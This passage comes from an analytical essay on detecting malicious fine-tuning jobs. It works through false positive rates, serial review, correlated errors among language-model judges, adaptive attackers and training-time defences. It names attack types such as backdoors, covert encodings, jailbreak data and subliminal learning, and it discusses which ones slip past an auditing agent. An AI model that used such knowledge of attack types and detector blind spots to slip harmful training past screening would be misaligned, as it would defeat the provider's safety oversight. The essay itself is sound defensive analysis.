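If the example provider caught all 100 attacks each month, it could raise 50 false alarms and still match Axelsson's ratio of two real alarms in every three. That allows a false positive rate of 1 in 2,000 benign jobs, fifty times Axelsson's rate. The auditing agent's estimated rate of 1 in 100 is twenty times too high. Because the agent catches only 56 of the attacks, matching the ratio would limit it to 28 false alarms, or about 1 in 3,600 benign jobs.

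A provider that scans training examples one by one faces the problem Axelsson described with log records. If a scan wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless examples, and one flagged example is enough to flag a job, a benign job with 1,000 examples has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm, assuming independent errors. If all jobs were that size, the example provider would wrongly flag about 9,500 a month.

Judging the whole job helps if the detector can use the extra evidence. Egler and colleagues' agent can read the dataset, choose questions based on what it finds, and compare the finished model's answers with the original's. It also has time to do this, because the example provider receives about 140 jobs an hour, compared with Erbacher's 120 million packets, and its customers may already be waiting hours for their models. A test that is far too slow for packets may therefore be practical for jobs,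 although Egler and colleagues say that their agent's cost needs to come down.

More evidence also gives a detector more chances to find something odd. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a system that checks people against 1,000 characteristics, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 particular characteristics is about 1 in 30 decillion, but if matching any 15 is enough, the system flags about 226 people in a city of one million innocent people. An auditor that becomes suspicious whenever it finds enough small oddities could flag honest jobs in the same way, so the additional evidence has to distinguish attacks from unusual but honest work.

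The case against automatic blocking still holds after the change of unit, because it depends on the PPV and not on what the provider counts. Most of the case for working on false positives first also holds. Perfect sensitivity would less than double the agent's PPV, but a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise it to 36% without catching any more attacks. Egler and colleagues want progress on both rates, and the weakness they stress is that attackers can still often get through. A lower false positive rate would not reduce the 44 attacks a month that the example provider misses.

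The claim that false alarms make a detector unusable is less well supported. The example provider's 1,055 flags a month come to about 35 a day, roughly two of them attacks. Axelsson would predict that reviewers would soon ignore such a queue, however short. The experiments give that prediction only limited support, and a small team could plausibly review 35 jobs a day.

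## The view that a flag is useful as a reason to look further

A low PPV matters much less if a flag leads only to another test. When a mammogram suggests breast cancer, doctors call the woman back for further imaging and sometimes a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue, before deciding whether to treat her. The mammogram narrows down who should have these slower tests, and a provider could use its detector in the same way.

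England's breast screening programme referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023–24 and found cancer in 16,677 of them, according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025). About three-quarters of the referrals were therefore false alarms, yet the NHS still urges women to attend. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports that the programme screened 2.15 million women the following year, 10.3% more than the year before. That implies it screened about 1.95 million women in 2023–24, recalled about 3.5% of them, and found 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women screened.

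The PPV of a recall, about 24%, is far above the 5.3% of the example provider's flags because cancer was more common among the screened women than attacks are among the provider's jobs. The programme recalled about 2.7% of the women in whom it found no cancer, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 37 even if it missed no cancers, whereas the auditing agent's estimated ratio is 56. If attacks were as common among jobs as cancers were among these women, about a third of the agent's flags would be correct.

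### Adding a review

Suppose the example provider sends every flagged job to a review that confirms 90% of attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of benign jobs. Suppose also, for now, that the review's errors are independent of the detector's. Each month the review receives about 56 attack jobs and 999 benign ones. It confirms 51 of the attacks and 50 of the benign jobs, so the PPV rises from 5.3% to about 50%.

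The odds form gives the same answer. The review has a likelihood ratio of 90% / 5%, or 18, and the two ratios multiply to about 1,010. That is just over the 999 needed for a PPV of 50% when 1 job in 1,000 is an attack. Two moderately good tests together reach a ratio that no single detector discussed so far comes near.

Adding the review lowers overall sensitivity from 56% to 51%, because it wrongly clears about 6 of the attacks it receives, in addition to the 44 that the detector misses. A job cleared by the review is still about six times as likely to be an attack as a job picked at random, because it was suspicious enough to reach the review.

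Giving the second test only to jobs flagged by the first is called testing in series. In parallel testing, every job gets both tests. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, show that if a case counts as positive only when both tests are positive, the two arrangements are equally accurate, but series testing needs fewer tests. A COVID-19 antibody survey in Norrbotten County, Sweden, gave the second test only after a positive first one, while one in Slovenia ran both tests on everyone.

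The provider could instead flag a job if either test is positive. That catches many more attacks, but the false alarms of the two tests add up:

| Arrangement | Jobs reviewed a month | Attacks caught | Benign jobs flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0 | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| Review alone, on every job | 100,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Both must flag, in series | 1,055 | 51 | 50 | 50% |
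| Both must flag, in parallel | 100,000 | 51 | 50 | 50% |
| Either may flag | 98,945 | 96 | 5,944 | 1.6% |

Used alone, the review is more sensitive than the detector but has a lower positive predictive value. It becomes useful after the detector has flagged jobs, because about 1 in 19 flagged jobs is an attack, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all jobs.

HIV programmes typically use a highly sensitive test first and a highly specific one second. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on neglected tropical diseases, recommends this pattern and adds that the second test can be more expensive or laborious because few people need it. A provider comparing detectors by PPV alone would choose the agent over the training monitor described earlier, but the monitor had a much higher sensitivity. If its error rates held for whole jobs, the monitor followed by the same review would catch 84 attacks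 a month instead of 51, with a final PPV of 34%, but the provider would have to review about 3,300 jobs instead of 1,055.

Lowering the auditing agent's own threshold is a much worse way to get a sensitive first test, because reviewing the roughly 4,000 extra flags would confirm only 3 or 4 more attacks.

### When the second test repeats the first one's mistakes

All these figures assume that the two tests are conditionally independent, which is often false. Conditional independence means that among benign jobs, a flag from the first test makes a flag from the second no more likely, and the same holds among attacks.

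In the extreme case, the review copies the detector's verdict every time. The provider then reviews 1,055 jobs, confirms all of them, and ends the month with the same 56 attacks, 999 false alarms and PPV of 5.3%. If the review instead clears a tenth of the attacks but none of the benign jobs, the PPV falls to 4.8%.

That second outcome is possible even if the review has a false positive rate of 5%. The detector wrongly flags 1% of benign jobs, and those could all be among the 5% that the review gets wrong. So a trial of the review on ordinary benign jobs would reveal little about how it will perform in practice. The provider needs to measure the review's false positive rate on benign jobs that the detector has flagged.

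Much weaker dependence also does serious damage. A study of tests for a disease in sheep, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, uses formulas that include a covariance, a measure of how far the tests err together. For two tests in series:

combined false positive rate = (first false positive rate × second false positive rate) + covariance

The covariance is the correlation between the errors times the product of their standard deviations. If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the combined rate for the example provider is 0.05%. A correlation of 0.1 on benign jobs adds 0.22 percentage points, raising false alarms from 50 to about 267 and cutting the PPV to 16%. Two rare errors would almost never coincide by chance, so even a slight tendency to coincide can multiply false alarms several times.

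Medicine has good data on what happens when doctors repeat the same test. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, reanalysed records of patients with symptoms who twice took a stool test for bowel cancer. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. If the errors had been independent, about 13 of the 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 did. The first test also missed one of the ten cancers, and the repeat missed it too. Requiring two positive results would have raised the PPV from 6.5% to 11%, compared with about 39% if the errors had been independent.

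Some of the auditing agent's mistakes probably recur when an audit is rerun. Egler and colleagues found that the agent gave high risk scores to a model trained on a public dataset about proteins and disease, because it mistook the data for false medical information. A rerun would not correct that mistake. Other mistakes look more like chance. At the threshold used for the example provider, the agent raised only one false alarm in 100 benign audits, so the other 19 audits of the same model did not repeat it. Reruns can remove such errors, which may be part of why having another agent review ten audits worked well. But a single false alarm is very little evidence about how often errors recur.

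Using a different language model for the review may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better and compared their errors. Ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so their combined votes carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. If the detector's and the review's errors on benign jobs had that correlation, the example provider's PPV after review would be 9%. (The judges erred far more often than either test is supposed to, so their correlation may not carry over.)

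Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a set of questions about safety, their average correlation was 0.60. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues, however, found almost no difference between judges from the same provider and judges from different ones. Mixing strong and weak models did help, since their errors had a correlation of only 0.07.

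Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two-stage systems in which a cheap classifier judged each case first and passed the ones it was unsure of to a language model. The classifier and the language models mostly failed on the same cases, even though the classifier gives probabilities without any written reasoning. When language models judged the cases that one classifier had got wrong with the most confidence, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors. Even with the best possible thresholds, the two-stage systems were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, although they were much cheaper. These systems passed on uncertain cases and not flagged ones, but shared errors also limit what a second judge can add when it reviews flagged cases.

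A review is therefore likely to add more if it draws on evidence that the detector never had. The agent sees the training data and the two models, but not who the customer is, what they do, or what the finished model is for. A reviewer could look up the protein dataset, find that it is public, and ask the customer about the project. Many of the alerts that Yang and colleagues counted had business explanations that rerunning a detection rule would not have supplied. The customer could lie, but the resulting error would have a different cause from the agent's misreading of a dataset, so the second test is still worth having. A reviewer who only reads the agent's report lacks this advantage, because the agent chose what went into it.

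### Several jobs from one customer

Many customers submit more than one job, since fine-tuning usually takes several attempts. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1%, a benign customer with 20 jobs has an 18% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99²⁰). A customer who submits 20 jobs every month has a 91% chance of at least one flag within a year. A rule that bans customers after a single flag would eventually ban most of the provider's busiest customers.

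The provider can also combine evidence from an account's jobs, and more jobs give it more evidence. Suppose 1 customer in 1,000 is an attacker who submits only attack jobs. One flag raises the probability that a customer is an attacker to 5.3%. A flag on the customer's next job multiplies the odds by 56 again, raising the probability to 76%. If that job passes instead, the odds are multiplied by 0.44 and the probability falls to 2.4%.

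An attacker who hides one attack among ordinary jobs is harder to find by this method, because the ordinary jobs look like evidence of innocence. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a simpler rule used in repeated medical screening, which counts a patient as positive after at least *k* positive results in *n* tests. For a customer with 20 jobs and independent errors, it works out as follows:

| Flags required | Benign customer | Attacker with 1 attack job in 20 | Attacker with 5 attack jobs in 20 |
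|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 2 or more | 1.7% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 0.9% | 65% |

Requiring two flags nearly eliminates false alarms about customers who submit many jobs and still catches most persistent attackers. But it is close to useless against someone who submits a single attack job, and one successful job may be all an attacker needs.

Pooling flags also goes wrong when the flags aren't independent. A laboratory that trains on the same protein data 20 times might get 20 flags, all caused by one misunderstanding. Multiplying the odds by 56 each time would make the laboratory look like a near-certain attacker. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* gives the example of a rare disease, where one positive test means almost nothing and repeated tests eventually settle the diagnosis, but only if they are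 independent given the patient's true state. A provider would do better to count flags on clearly different datasets and treat resubmissions of the same data as one piece of evidence.

If evidence accumulates, a provider also has to decide how long to wait for it. Ögüt, Çavuşoğlu and Raghunathan (2008) studied this question for computer networks in *Intrusion-detection policies for IT security breaches*. They proposed a waiting-time policy, which specifies how long to wait after an alarm before acting.

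They modelled the problem with stochastic dynamic programming, a method for choosing a sequence of actions when future events are uncertain, and derived the optimal waiting time. Because that policy is hard to apply in many situations, they also analysed a simpler "myopic" one. In their simulations, it behaved much like the optimal policy and did better than rules often used in practice, including "m-strike" rules that wait for a set number of alarms.

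Waiting for more evidence is attractive if the suspect will keep producing it and can't do much damage in the meantime. Both conditions can fail for fine-tuning jobs. A customer who submits one job and stops gives the detector nothing more to judge, and an attacker who downloads the weights of an open model already has what they wanted. A provider that hosts the model can hold it back while gathering more evidence, which delays the customer if they are benign, or release it and watch its use closely. The customer's prompts are evidence that the original audit didn't have, but the provider gets them only after releasing the model.

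### Reviewer hours

A practical objection is that reviewers are scarce. The workload is the number of flags multiplied by the time each review takes. In the table, a full-time reviewer is assumed to have 140 hours a month for cases.

| Time per review | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers | Hours per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 88 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 30 minutes | 528 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 1,055 | 7.5 | 21 |
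| 4 hours | 4,221 | 30 | 83 |

Erbacher assumed five minutes per network alarm. That seems too short for reading a dataset and contacting a customer, so the lower rows are probably more realistic. Even so, four to eight people is a small team for a company that handles 100,000 jobs a month.

Nearly all of this review work is on benign jobs, so the amount barely depends on how common attacks are. If only 1 job in 10,000 were an attack, the provider would still have about 1,006 jobs to review, but would catch 5 attacks instead of 51. At an hour per review, that is about 200 hours for each attack caught. The workload grows with the false positive rate, and at a rate of 5%, hour-long reviews would take 36 people.

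About 35 flags arrive each day, so a team that can review only 30 has a backlog of 150 after a month, and each newly flagged customer waits five days. The provider then has to hire more reviewers, flag fewer jobs, or release some of them unreviewed. Hurrying the reviews could make them less accurate, and the calculation depends on their accuracy. The volunteers in the login-alarm experiment judged only about three-quarters of alarms correctly. If the provider's reviewers cleared three-quarters of the benign jobs instead of 95%, 250 false alarms would remain and the PPV would be 17%.

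Running an automated test on flagged jobs before staff review them could shorten the queue. Egler and colleagues report that a basic audit takes several minutes, so auditing each flagged job ten more times is feasible. The provider would run about 10,600 of these audits instead of a million. They would remove the false alarms that arise by chance, leaving staff to handle the ones caused by the data.

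### The attacks that no reviewer sees

The harder objection is that a review can't recover an attack that the detector missed. Fanshawe and colleagues make this point about medical tests in series, where a patient with a false negative on the first test never gets the second, however good it is. If the example provider's review were perfect, every confirmed flag would be correct, but 44 of the 100 attacks would still get through. A more careful review therefore improves the PPV but can't raise overall sensitivity above 56%.

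Reviewing a random sample of unflagged jobs would catch few of the missed attacks. A thousand unflagged jobs would contain 0.4 attacks on average, and the review would wrongly flag about 50 benign jobs. Catching the missed attacks requires a more sensitive first test, a second detector running alongside it, or monitoring once the model is in use.

Breast screening has the same gap. Some women are diagnosed with cancer between screening appointments, and English guidance, *Breast screening*, sets out how services should report, classify and monitor these "interval cancers". A screening service therefore learns something about the women it did not recall, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in time. A fine-tuning provider may not learn about an attack its detector missed, because the attacker has every reason to keep it hidden.

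## The view that adapting attackers undermine fixed error rates

Unlike tumors in breast cancer screening, attackers can read about a detector, notice which jobs the provider blocks, and change their methods. The calculations so far have treated the auditing agent's sensitivity of 56.2% as fixed. People who take this third view object that this figure describes only the attacks in one test set and may become outdated once attackers know about the agent.

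Egler and colleagues partly agree. They expect new attacks that their agent may miss. Their own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a sophisticated adversary might succeed. In some attacks, each training example looks harmless on its own.

Malware detection has had a similar problem for longer. *TESSERACT* (2024), which presents a method for testing malware classifiers over time, reports that their performance may not stay consistent even with retraining. This shows that a detector's performance figures from launch can become outdated, though it doesn't isolate the effect of deliberate evasion, since software also changes for other reasons.

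### How the mix of attacks changes sensitivity

Sensitivity can fall even if nobody invents a new attack. Suppose a detector catches 90% of one type of attack and 20% of another. Its overall sensitivity then depends on how many attackers use each type. The table shows this for the example provider, with 100 attacks a month and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attackers using the harder type | Sensitivity | Attacks missed | PPV |
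|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10 | 8.3% |
| Half | 55% | 45 | 5.2% |
| Nine in ten | 27% | 73 | 2.6% |
| All | 20% | 80 | 2.0% |

Every row of the table uses the same detector. If attackers learn which type of attack works better, they will tend to switch to it, so sensitivity to the hardest type to detect is a safer guide to the future than average sensitivity.

The attacks that the provider catches overrepresent the type that is easier to detect. When attackers split evenly between the two types, 45 of the 55 attacks caught are of the easier type, so a provider that judged by its own catches would think that about four-fifths of attackers used it.

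Egler and colleagues' 56.2% is also an average of this kind. It applies to attackers who choose each of the eight test attacks equally often, but real attackers have no reason to do so, and the agent's success varied with the type of attack.

Medical researchers call the same problem spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. They observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Advanced disease is usually easier to detect than early disease. Similarly, a pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic, where most of the pregnant women are well past the first weeks, than in the wider community.

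They give a hypothetical example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compared hospital patients who had an infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another tested the general population and found 72% and 92% respectively. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, the PPV is 78% using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's. Prevalence is the same in both calculations, so the PPV is lower because the likelihood ratio falls from 32 to 9.

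There is also evidence of this effect outside medicine. American police forces train some officers to recognise drug use from a person's behaviour and physical signs. In a laboratory study discussed in *Methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, these officers were less accurate with people who had taken a lower dose of a drug than with those who had taken a higher dose of the same drug.

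Sensitivity can change without affecting how strongly a positive result indicates an attack. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the word "bias" for cases where the likelihood ratio changes as well. That happens in the table above, where the ratio falls from 90 in the first row to 20 in the last.

Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating a test in the population where doctors will use it. This works well if the population stays much the same. A provider that follows this advice and measures sensitivity on last year's real attacks could still get the wrong figure for this year, because attackers may have changed their methods in response to the detector.

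### What a falling PPV can mean

A provider may not be able to recognize such a change from its PPV alone, because the PPV also falls when a detector deters attackers. The table compares the example provider's position at launch with three possible later scenarios.

| | Attack jobs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100 | 56 | 44 | 999 | 5.3% |
| Sensitivity drops to 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 999 | 1.0% |
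| Deterrence cuts attacks tenfold | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.56% |
| Attacks triple and sensitivity drops to 30% | 300 | 90 | 210 | 997 | 8.3% |

The PPV is lowest in the third row, where the fewest attacks get through, and highest in the last row, where the most do. A manager who measured success by PPV would therefore misjudge both cases.

The number of flags doesn't help either, since the provider gets 1,009 in the second row and 1,006 in the third. Even a perfect review of every flag wouldn't show whether sensitivity or the number of attacks had fallen, because a tenfold fall in either would give a PPV of 0.56%. If sensitivity fell tenfold, to 5.6%, 94 attacks would get through each month, compared with 4 if attacks fell tenfold. To tell which has happened, the provider needs separate evidence about either the detector's sensitivity or the prevalence of attacks.

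Deterrence may also achieve less than the table suggests. An attacker who gives up on one provider can go to another or download an open-weight model, so attacks can fall on one service without falling overall.

### Training methods that preserve safeguards

People who expect attackers to adapt often prefer to change the training so that safeguards survive whatever data a customer submits. The defence in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), for example, is applied entirely before the customer's job and needs no access to their data. Such a method never flags a job, so it has no PPV and is no less reliable when attacks are rare.

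Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, change the training at two points. Before any customer submits a job, they train the model so that small changes to its weights do little to make harmful answers more likely. During the customer's job, they then decide how much the model should learn from each example by comparing the customer's answer with a standard refusal:

importance of an example ∝ (probability of the customer's answer / probability of a refusal)^(1/τ)

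The probabilities come from the model itself, and τ controls how strongly the method favours some examples over others. If the safeguards are working, the model assigns a higher probability to a refusal after a harmful request, so it learns little from harmful examples.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model, with harmful examples making up a fifth of the training data. The share of malicious prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 34% to 7%, averaged over four tasks. Accuracy rose on three of the tasks. On the fourth, a test of general instruction-following, 24% of answers to malicious prompts were still harmful, and the score fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. That drop is only three or four answers out of 105 in a single run, so it may be due to chance.

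Attention heads are the parts of a language model that control how much each word draws on the words before it. They often concentrate their attention on one position, usually the first. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that some heads do this more strongly for harmful answers than for refusals, and that training on more harmful data increases the number of such heads. Their method penalises this pattern during the customer's fine-tuning job.

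When a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the defence cut Llama3-8B's share of harmful answers from 27.6% to 8.9% and raised its accuracy on school maths problems from 64.7% to 68.5%. With no harmful examples, it still cut the share from 15.1% to 5.5%, so it could also help benign customers like the bank in the first section.

The defence had some drawbacks for benign customers. Accuracy at sorting news articles fell from 90.3% to 88.6%. Training took 0.24 hours instead of 0.19, about a quarter longer, though Liu and colleagues call the difference negligible. When they made each training step a tenth of its usual size, the model scored 19.4% on the maths problems, compared with 47.7% without the defence.

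Screening and training defences affect benign jobs differently. The example provider's detector wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 benign jobs each month and leaves the rest unaffected. A training defence affects all of them, usually only slightly. But the customers it harms most may never find out why their model learned so poorly, whereas a customer whose job the provider blocks can complain.

Some defences cost certain customers a great deal. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several that a provider could apply during a job:

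- A penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented it from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols. It scored 0% on the first altered version of the task, compared with 30% after ordinary training. The same penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese.
- Steering the model towards an "evil" persona during training, so that the training itself has less reason to push it that way, cut emergent misalignment by 96.6%. But when they used a strong version in reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of supplying them, maths accuracy was 38%. It was 91% without the steering and 66% before any training.
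- Mixing in 5% of carefully chosen safe examples cut emergent misalignment by 94.3% and did little damage to the benign tasks.

The third method doesn't preserve safeguards "whatever the data", though it seems to offer the best trade-off. It is meant to stop bad behaviour from spreading to unrelated subjects while still letting the customer train the behaviour in the data. After training on harmful medical advice, the model still gave misaligned answers to about half of the medical questions.

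The objection to fixed error rates also applies to these defences, because researchers measure them on known attacks too. *Antibody* and *Surgery* used openly harmful examples, many of which an ordinary content scan would probably catch, so their results provide little evidence about the attacks that most worry people who hold this view. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, acknowledge that a related method may protect less well against harmful behaviour that differs substantially from the examples used to build the defence.

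Some researchers do test against attackers who adapt. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests its defence against four categories of attack that someone familiar with the defence might use. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on open-weight models, and in all 72 runs the defended model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. The attacker in those tests controlled the whole training process, so the result is less worrying for a provider that runs the training itself.

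### Why detection may still be worthwhile

Defenders of screening reply that a detector can be useful even if attackers sometimes get around it, partly because it makes attacks harder. The type of attack that Egler and colleagues' agent caught least often is one they consider less likely in practice, because it may require something few attackers have. If a detector pushes attackers from easy methods to difficult ones, some will fail or give up.

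Unlike a training defence, detection also identifies accounts. Even if sensitivity fell to 10%, an attacker who submitted ten attack jobs would have a 65% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming independent errors. The provider could then examine the account's other jobs. This helps much less if attackers can easily open new accounts.

A provider can use both a detector and a training defence. The defence could reduce the damage from attacks that the detector misses. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, covers controls on the model alongside classifiers and monitoring of users.

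Detectors can improve too. Egler and colleagues kept their agent's instructions general, without pointing to particular attacks, so that it might detect new ones. They can also change the language model it runs on. With access to only the fine-tuning data and the models before and after fine-tuning, the agent caught 20.3% of attacks when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and 16.6% on OpenAI's o3, both at a false positive rate of 1%. A provider could rerun this comparison whenever a better model comes out.

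Regular re-testing would show whether these improvements were keeping up. *TESSERACT* evaluates malware classifiers over successive periods, such as the next three months, instead of giving one figure for all time. A provider could do the same every quarter, using some attack types that the detector's developers had not seen when they last updated it. At a fixed false positive rate, checked against recent benign jobs, the tests would measure:

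- sensitivity to familiar types, in case an update has made the detector worse at them
- sensitivity to unseen types, and how far it falls short of the figure for familiar ones
- the lowest sensitivity for any type, since attackers may settle on that one
- how much an update improves sensitivity to types that were new in the previous round

These tests would also help explain a falling PPV. Out of 20 test attacks, a detector that still had a sensitivity of 56% would catch about 11, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 10% would catch about 2. Even such a small test would usually distinguish deterrence from a failing detector, provided that the test attacks resembled the real ones, some of which the provider would have to guess.

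## How well detectors' error rates are known

All three views rely on measured error rates, and the example provider's rates come from a single experiment on 13 fine-tuned models. False alarms are a much smaller problem if the detector's real false positive rate is a tenth of the estimate, but if it is five times the estimate, reviewing every flag takes a department instead of a small team. Published experiments give a rough idea of how many known attacks a detector catches, but they provide much less evidence about how often it would flag ordinary customers.

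### The auditing-agent experiment

Egler and colleagues fine-tuned their 13 models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The eight attacks came from earlier research and fell into six types: jailbreak prompts, covert encodings, backdoors, emergent misalignment, a small amount of harmful data mixed into a large harmless set, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from data that look meaningless. The researchers confirmed that each attack worked before including it. They trained two of the five benign models on Alpaca and HelpSteer, public collections of general instructions and answers, and the other three on the protein dataset, text in Kashmiri, and the insecure code written for teaching.

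The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions and no special training. Depending on the setup, it could read training examples, get summaries of the whole dataset, question the original and fine-tuned models, give either model a standard set of 330 harmful questions, adapt those questions to patterns it noticed in the data, and run code. The agent chose which tools to use and when to stop. It scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 9 and 10 meant severe and systematic safety failures.

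The researchers tried nine sets of tools. The table gives the sensitivity for the main ones, at thresholds that allow false alarms in 0%, 1% or 5% of the benign audits.

| Tools | Sensitivity at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
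| Data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted test and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Super-agent with data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The super-agent in the last row reviews ten ordinary audits, and can read their full transcripts and investigate for itself. Egler and colleagues built it because a single agent can fixate on particular examples and scores vary between audits of the same model. Using the same two tools, it raised sensitivity at zero false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

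In the 5% column, every set with more than two tools catches between 51% and 60% of attacks. The results in the other two columns vary much more. Letting the agent run code raised its sensitivity from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but by only 0.6 percentage points at 5%. Code does help the agent with encoded attacks, but a gain that depends so heavily on the threshold probably comes from a few benign audits that happened to get very high scores.

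The counts behind the example provider's detector show how this happens. With all its tools, the agent gave ten of the 160 attack audits a score of 10, and gave no benign audit that score. It gave a 9 to another 80 attack audits and to one benign audit. If that benign audit had scored 8, the table would show a sensitivity of 56.2% instead of 6.2% with no false alarms.

Some entries don't match any threshold a provider could choose. For example, 4.2% of 160 audits is 6.7, and 60.1% is 96.2. Egler and colleagues probably interpolated between neighbouring thresholds, which is common practice but makes the results look finer-grained than an 11-point scale allows.

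### Why benign jobs got high scores

Some of the high scores for benign models reflected the real weaknesses mentioned earlier. The Kashmiri model sometimes answered harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The teaching code could give an attacker working exploits. In one audit, the agent sent a disguised request for ways to destroy property. The original model refused, but the model trained on Alpaca listed some.

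The agent's instructions also help to explain these scores. The agent is told to check whether the fine-tuned model is unsafe, based on whether it refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to be dangerous, and whether bad behaviour spreads to other subjects. It is not told to check whether the customer meant any harm, although its verdicts are scored mainly against the customer's intent.

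A better auditor could have a higher false positive rate because, as Egler and colleagues acknowledge, a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model. They saw a similar trade-off when they changed the model behind the agent. Qwen 2.5 72B gave benign jobs suitably low scores but failed to draw out the attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4 drew out more attacks and raised more false alarms. Much more capable models have come out since, and it is unclear from these results whether they would mostly find more attacks or mostly find small weaknesses that benign models also have.

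### One false alarm in a hundred audits

The 1% false positive rate comes from one false alarm in 100 benign audits. If the audits are independent, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025% to 5.4% for the true rate. In repeated experiments, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

For the example provider, that range means between 25 and about 5,400 false alarms a month. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the PPV could be as high as 69% or as low as 1%. If each review takes an hour, the provider needs between one part-time reviewer and 39 full-time ones. The earlier figure of 5.3% is the best single estimate, but the experiment doesn't rule out that most of the detector's flags are correct.

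Uncertainty about sensitivity matters less. The agent flagged 90 of 160 attack audits, which gives an interval of about 48% to 64% if the audits are independent. With the false positive rate held at 1%, varying sensitivity across that range changes the PPV only from 4.6% to 6.0%. Nearly all the uncertainty in the PPV therefore comes from the false positive rate, which the experiment estimated from fewer audits and fewer models.

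Neither interval accounts for how Egler and colleagues chose the tools. They highlighted the best of nine sets after seeing the results. Some of the lead of a set chosen this way is usually luck, so if the experiment were repeated, sensitivity would probably be somewhat lower at the same false positive rate.

### Twenty audits of the same model

The intervals also assume that the 100 benign audits are independent, but they are 20 audits each of five models. Repeating an audit shows how consistently the agent judges that model but reveals little about how the agent would judge a new one, and each fine-tuning job a provider screens produces a new model.

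Suppose 1 in 20 benign datasets has something suspicious about it, and the agent always flags those datasets and never flags the others. Its false positive rate is then 5%. If the experiment ran 100 audits on five randomly chosen datasets, there would be a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that it included none of the suspicious ones and recorded no false alarms. If each audit used a different dataset, the chance of no false alarms would be only 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰).

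Statisticians call this clustering. A standard formula converts clustered observations into the number of independent ones that would carry the same information:

effective number of audits = total audits / (1 + (audits per model − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the verdicts of two audits of the same model. If ρ is 0, the 100 audits are worth 100 independent audits. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 34, and if ρ is 0.5, fewer than 10. If the agent always reaches the same verdict on the same model, ρ is 1 and the 100 audits are worth 5.

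The single false alarm at the chosen threshold isn't enough to determine ρ. The protein model's high average scores suggest that the agent's errors cluster at lower thresholds. The eight attacks are clusters too, and the agent's success varied a lot between them, so the 48% to 64% interval for sensitivity is also too narrow as a guide to new attacks.

A newer detector's false alarms were clustered. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, audited 30 clean fine-tuned models three times each, with different random seeds, and the detector flagged the same one model all three times. That is 3 false alarms in 90 audits (interval 0.7% to 9.4%), or 1 in 30 models (interval 0.1% to 17%). The estimate is 3.3% either way, but only the wider interval applies to new customers.

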